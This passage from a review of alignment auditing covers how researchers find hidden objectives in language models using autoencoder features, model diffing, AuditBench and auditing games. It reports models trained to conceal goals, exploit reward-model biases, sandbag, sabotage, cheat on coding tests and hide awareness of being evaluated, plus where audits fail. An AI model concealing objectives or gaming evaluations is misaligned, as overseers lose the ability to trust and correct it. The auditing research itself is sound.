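These features explained a hazard that people had already found by reading the model's answers. The researchers used the known misbehaviour to choose both the prompts and the features, and they acknowledge that this made the audit easier. When they ranked the features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor who read a hundred labels might have noticed them. But without a known misbehaviour to measure, the auditor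 couldn't have used step 2 to tell which of the hundred mattered. The auditor might also have got the idea of a persona from reading the written reasoning of reasoning models that the researchers rewarded for bad advice, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

The features responded earlier than the behavioural test. The researchers varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The behavioural test used 44 prompts, and a larger one might have caught the problem sooner. The researchers also knew to watch this feature only because of the earlier, obvious cases. However, the feature was also more active in a model with a related hazard, which had been trained to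 cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same comparison to open models. It also cites studies that found directions for misalignment, or readable traces of the fine-tuning data, without an autoencoder. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing activations between versions of a model, with or without an autoencoder.

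*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared reading models' answers with using features to find differences between the models. Both methods used two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the reading method, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, then summarised groups of similar descriptions as hypotheses. The feature method ran the answers through a separate "reader" model with an autoencoder. The features whose firing rates differed most between the two sets of answers became the hypotheses. A language model then judged all the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

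The two methods produced hypotheses that applied about equally often and identified the right model about equally often. On a model with emergent misalignment, both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypotheses from reading plainly called it unethical or dangerous, while those from the feature method called it oversimplified or overconfident. Only reading showed that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. When the researchers compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that one used more tables, though the feature method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters.

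Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its users were women. A later check showed that the model's answers to the prompts never expressed this assumption. The reader model processes only text, so the study doesn't test features of the audited model's own activations. Kempf and colleagues think access to those activations could plausibly have exposed the assumption.

### Comparing a model with a panel

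An auditor may have no earlier version of a model to compare it with, for instance when the model comes from another company. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose comparing it with a panel of other models. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features jointly on four models. To audit a fifth, they ran the same text through all five and fitted a linear map from the shared features to the fifth model's activations. A second, smaller autoencoder then learned features for whatever the panel's features couldn't reconstruct.

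In a controlled test, researchers trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, or advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the planted objective than on control transcripts. In the autoencoder for the remainder, a feature for the objective ranked first every time. In the two alternatives they tried on Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for a pair of models.

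This ranking requires the auditor to know already which transcripts are suspicious. The planted objective appeared in all of those transcripts, so reading a few or counting words would have revealed the dessert. An auditor willing to read 20 labels would also have found it with either alternative. Part of the difference in rank may come from the training data, because the autoencoder for the remainder was trained on the suspicious and control transcripts, while the alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens.

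Wu and Che also examined an unmodified Qwen 2.5. On political prompts, its remainder contained features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order. The researchers then chose prompts on which Qwen always framed social issues around law and order. Suppressing the features reduced the rate of this framing from 100 to 42 per cent, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. This is closer to a real discovery because nobody had planted anything in the model, although the researchers had to choose politics as the topic first. The method also treats anything all the panel models share as normal, so a hazard they have in common with the audited model would not appear in the remainder.

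### The hidden-objective game

In a blind test, the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate or for answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

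Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. The successful teams' methods included questioning the model, searching its training data and inspecting autoencoder features. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. Because that team lacked both the activations and the training data, its failure doesn't show which of the two accounts for the other teams' success. The training data included documents that described the biases outright, so a search could reveal the answer directly. The autoencoder had also been trained on those documents, an advantage that an outside auditor may not have.

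Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeats the game with AI agents, which can play many times without remembering the answer. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would succeed at least once 43 per cent of the time, so the extra attempts alone could account for the gain. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. It developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated their scores.

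In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. After it had learned to conceal its objective, automated questioning almost never got it to admit the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a text about "the assistant". In the original game, these two methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, respectively. At the higher rate, 20 samples would include at least one revelation about 91 per cent of the time. How much an auditor can learn from outputs therefore depends heavily on how well the model conceals its objective.

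The researchers then used a public autoencoder that had never been trained on their modified model. They added up each feature's activity at the token that introduces the assistant's answer, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One, feature 30277, fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. The researchers could recognise the pattern at once because they already knew the biases. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know about them.

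### Which tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, because a game with one model and one objective can't show which tools work in general. The researchers made the models from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

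| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. They outperformed ordinary chat only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. Honesty steering made models falsely report faults, which led the agent to investigate problems that didn't exist. Autoencoder features helped little on any type of model.

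Features helped the agent find one behaviour that it usually missed. The model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about subjects it hadn't thought of, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. But reading the model's outputs was more reliable when the agent used text completion or prefilling with varied prompts, each of which exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

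The agent could also fail to use good evidence from features. On a model that wrote code only to pass the tests, the autoencoder displayed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Their autoencoder tool also showed the features active on 50 general prompts, without comparing them with the original Llama. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about ranking features by how much they changed, the method OpenAI used to find the toxic persona.

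Reading may be enough to audit a model that doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models to examine, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models.

Odd behaviour can also mislead auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately do badly on tests. Two of the five models did so, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors identified one of the two and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The distracting habits also set off linear probes for deception. The researchers tried autoencoders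 only after the game, when they knew the answers, so the study doesn't show whether features would have prevented these mistakes.

### Awareness of being tested

Companies now inspect features when they audit their own models. One concern is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Transcripts sometimes include an explicit suspicion of testing, so auditors can add this concept to their list from reading transcripts alone. Inspecting activations can reveal cases in which the suspicion doesn't appear in the transcript.

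Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring this unspoken awareness and on inhibiting its internal representations. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic inhibited them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic also monitored features throughout part of the model's training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated system first identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, awareness of evaluation and distress, then sampled training transcripts and flagged some for attention. The monitoring therefore started from a list of concepts, even though the features came from inside the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, gives examples of the features' labels, including "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

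Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is often aware of being evaluated or graded and doesn't always say so. Its interpretability analyses also indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, it is aware that those actions are transgressive.

Natural-language autoencoders, a newer method described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, produce descriptions without a dictionary of features. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description can mention a concept nobody listed.

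Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned it. The rate on ordinary conversations was 4 per cent, so a figure just over 5 per cent would be weak evidence. However, the measured awareness changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness directly. The method also helped to trace the model's occasional unexplained replies in Russian to malformed training data, though anyone reading the transcripts could have noticed the Russian without the descriptions.

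### From a suspicious unit to a tested concept

A label from any of these methods is a hypothesis about the model. An auditor can test it by combining the two directions of evaluation, first deriving a concept from the units and then treating that concept like a hazard named in advance.

| Stage | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Rank the units on odd transcripts, or by their change between versions | A hazard missing from the auditor's list |
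| 2. Label the top units from the audited model's own transcripts | A label that fits only ordinary text |
| 3. Write down a definition and have two people apply it | A concept too vague to mark consistently |
| 4. Mark fresh answers from the audited model and an earlier version | Normal behaviour mistaken for a hazard |
| 5. Score the unit on those answers | False alarms and missed cases |
| 6. Search all the units again and train a probe | A poor choice of unit |
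| 7. Look for the cause | A symptom mistaken for the whole problem |

Feature 30277 from the replicated auditing game shows how this could work. The first two stages below use real findings, but the counts in the later stages are made up.

In stage 1, the feature is among the 20 most active at the start of the model's answers. An auditor who labelled it from ordinary text would probably write "technical and scientific content", because in the original Llama it fires mainly on subjects such as chemistry and technology. That label is reasonable, but an auditor relying on it would miss the hazard. The stage 2 transcripts suggest the label "unrequested additions", since they contain film recommendations, populations in brackets and appeals to vote that nobody asked for. InterpAgent's cycle of testing and revising labels could do some of this relabelling.

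For stage 3, the auditor defines the concept as "a detail or suggestion that the user didn't ask for and that doesn't help to answer the request". Two people mark the same 50 answers and disagree about safety warnings, so the auditor excludes those from the definition. The auditor has to settle the definition before anyone looks at the fresh data, because otherwise the auditor could adjust it until it matched the feature.

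Stage 4 uses 1,000 new prompts, chosen without reference to the feature. The markers find needless additions in 200 of the audited model's answers, but in only 50 of the original Llama's. The difference suggests that the later training made the behaviour more common. Comparing features with the original model also helps separate the effects of later training from what was already there. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study posted on a forum, found 43 features whose activity differed between answers in which the replicated model hid its objective and answers in which it confessed. A comparison with the original model showed that some of the 43 reflected language patterns from before the deceptive training.

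The results of stage 5 are mixed:

| Answers from the audited model | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| With a needless addition | 200 | 150 |
| Technical, without one | 100 | 90 |
| Other, without one | 700 | 35 |

The feature has a recall of 75 per cent and a precision of 55 per cent (150/275). Most of the false alarms come from its older association with technical subjects. Of the 50 additions it missed, 40 are unnecessary chocolate in recipes.

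In stage 6, the auditor uses these marked answers to search for other units and finds one that responds to the recipes. The auditor also trains a probe on the same answers, then compares it with the pair of features on another 1,000 fresh answers to rule out lucky matches. If the probe does better, the auditor can use it for monitoring. Feature 30277 will still have been useful because it suggested what the probe should detect.

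The concept so far describes only a symptom. In stage 7, an auditor with access to the training data could search it for film recommendations and would find the documents about reward models. Without the data, the auditor could check whether the behaviour extends to cases the model was never rewarded for. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues held back five biases from the later training, and the model began to exploit those more often too. A general objective of pleasing reward models explains that better than separate habits would.

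The procedure can miss a hazard at the first stage, because a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The unit for that behaviour may be inactive in all the other conversations, or the dictionary may have no unit for it. Nobody can calculate recall over unknown hazards, so the nearest substitute is to measure it on planted ones. With the best tool in AuditBench, the agent failed to find the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally.
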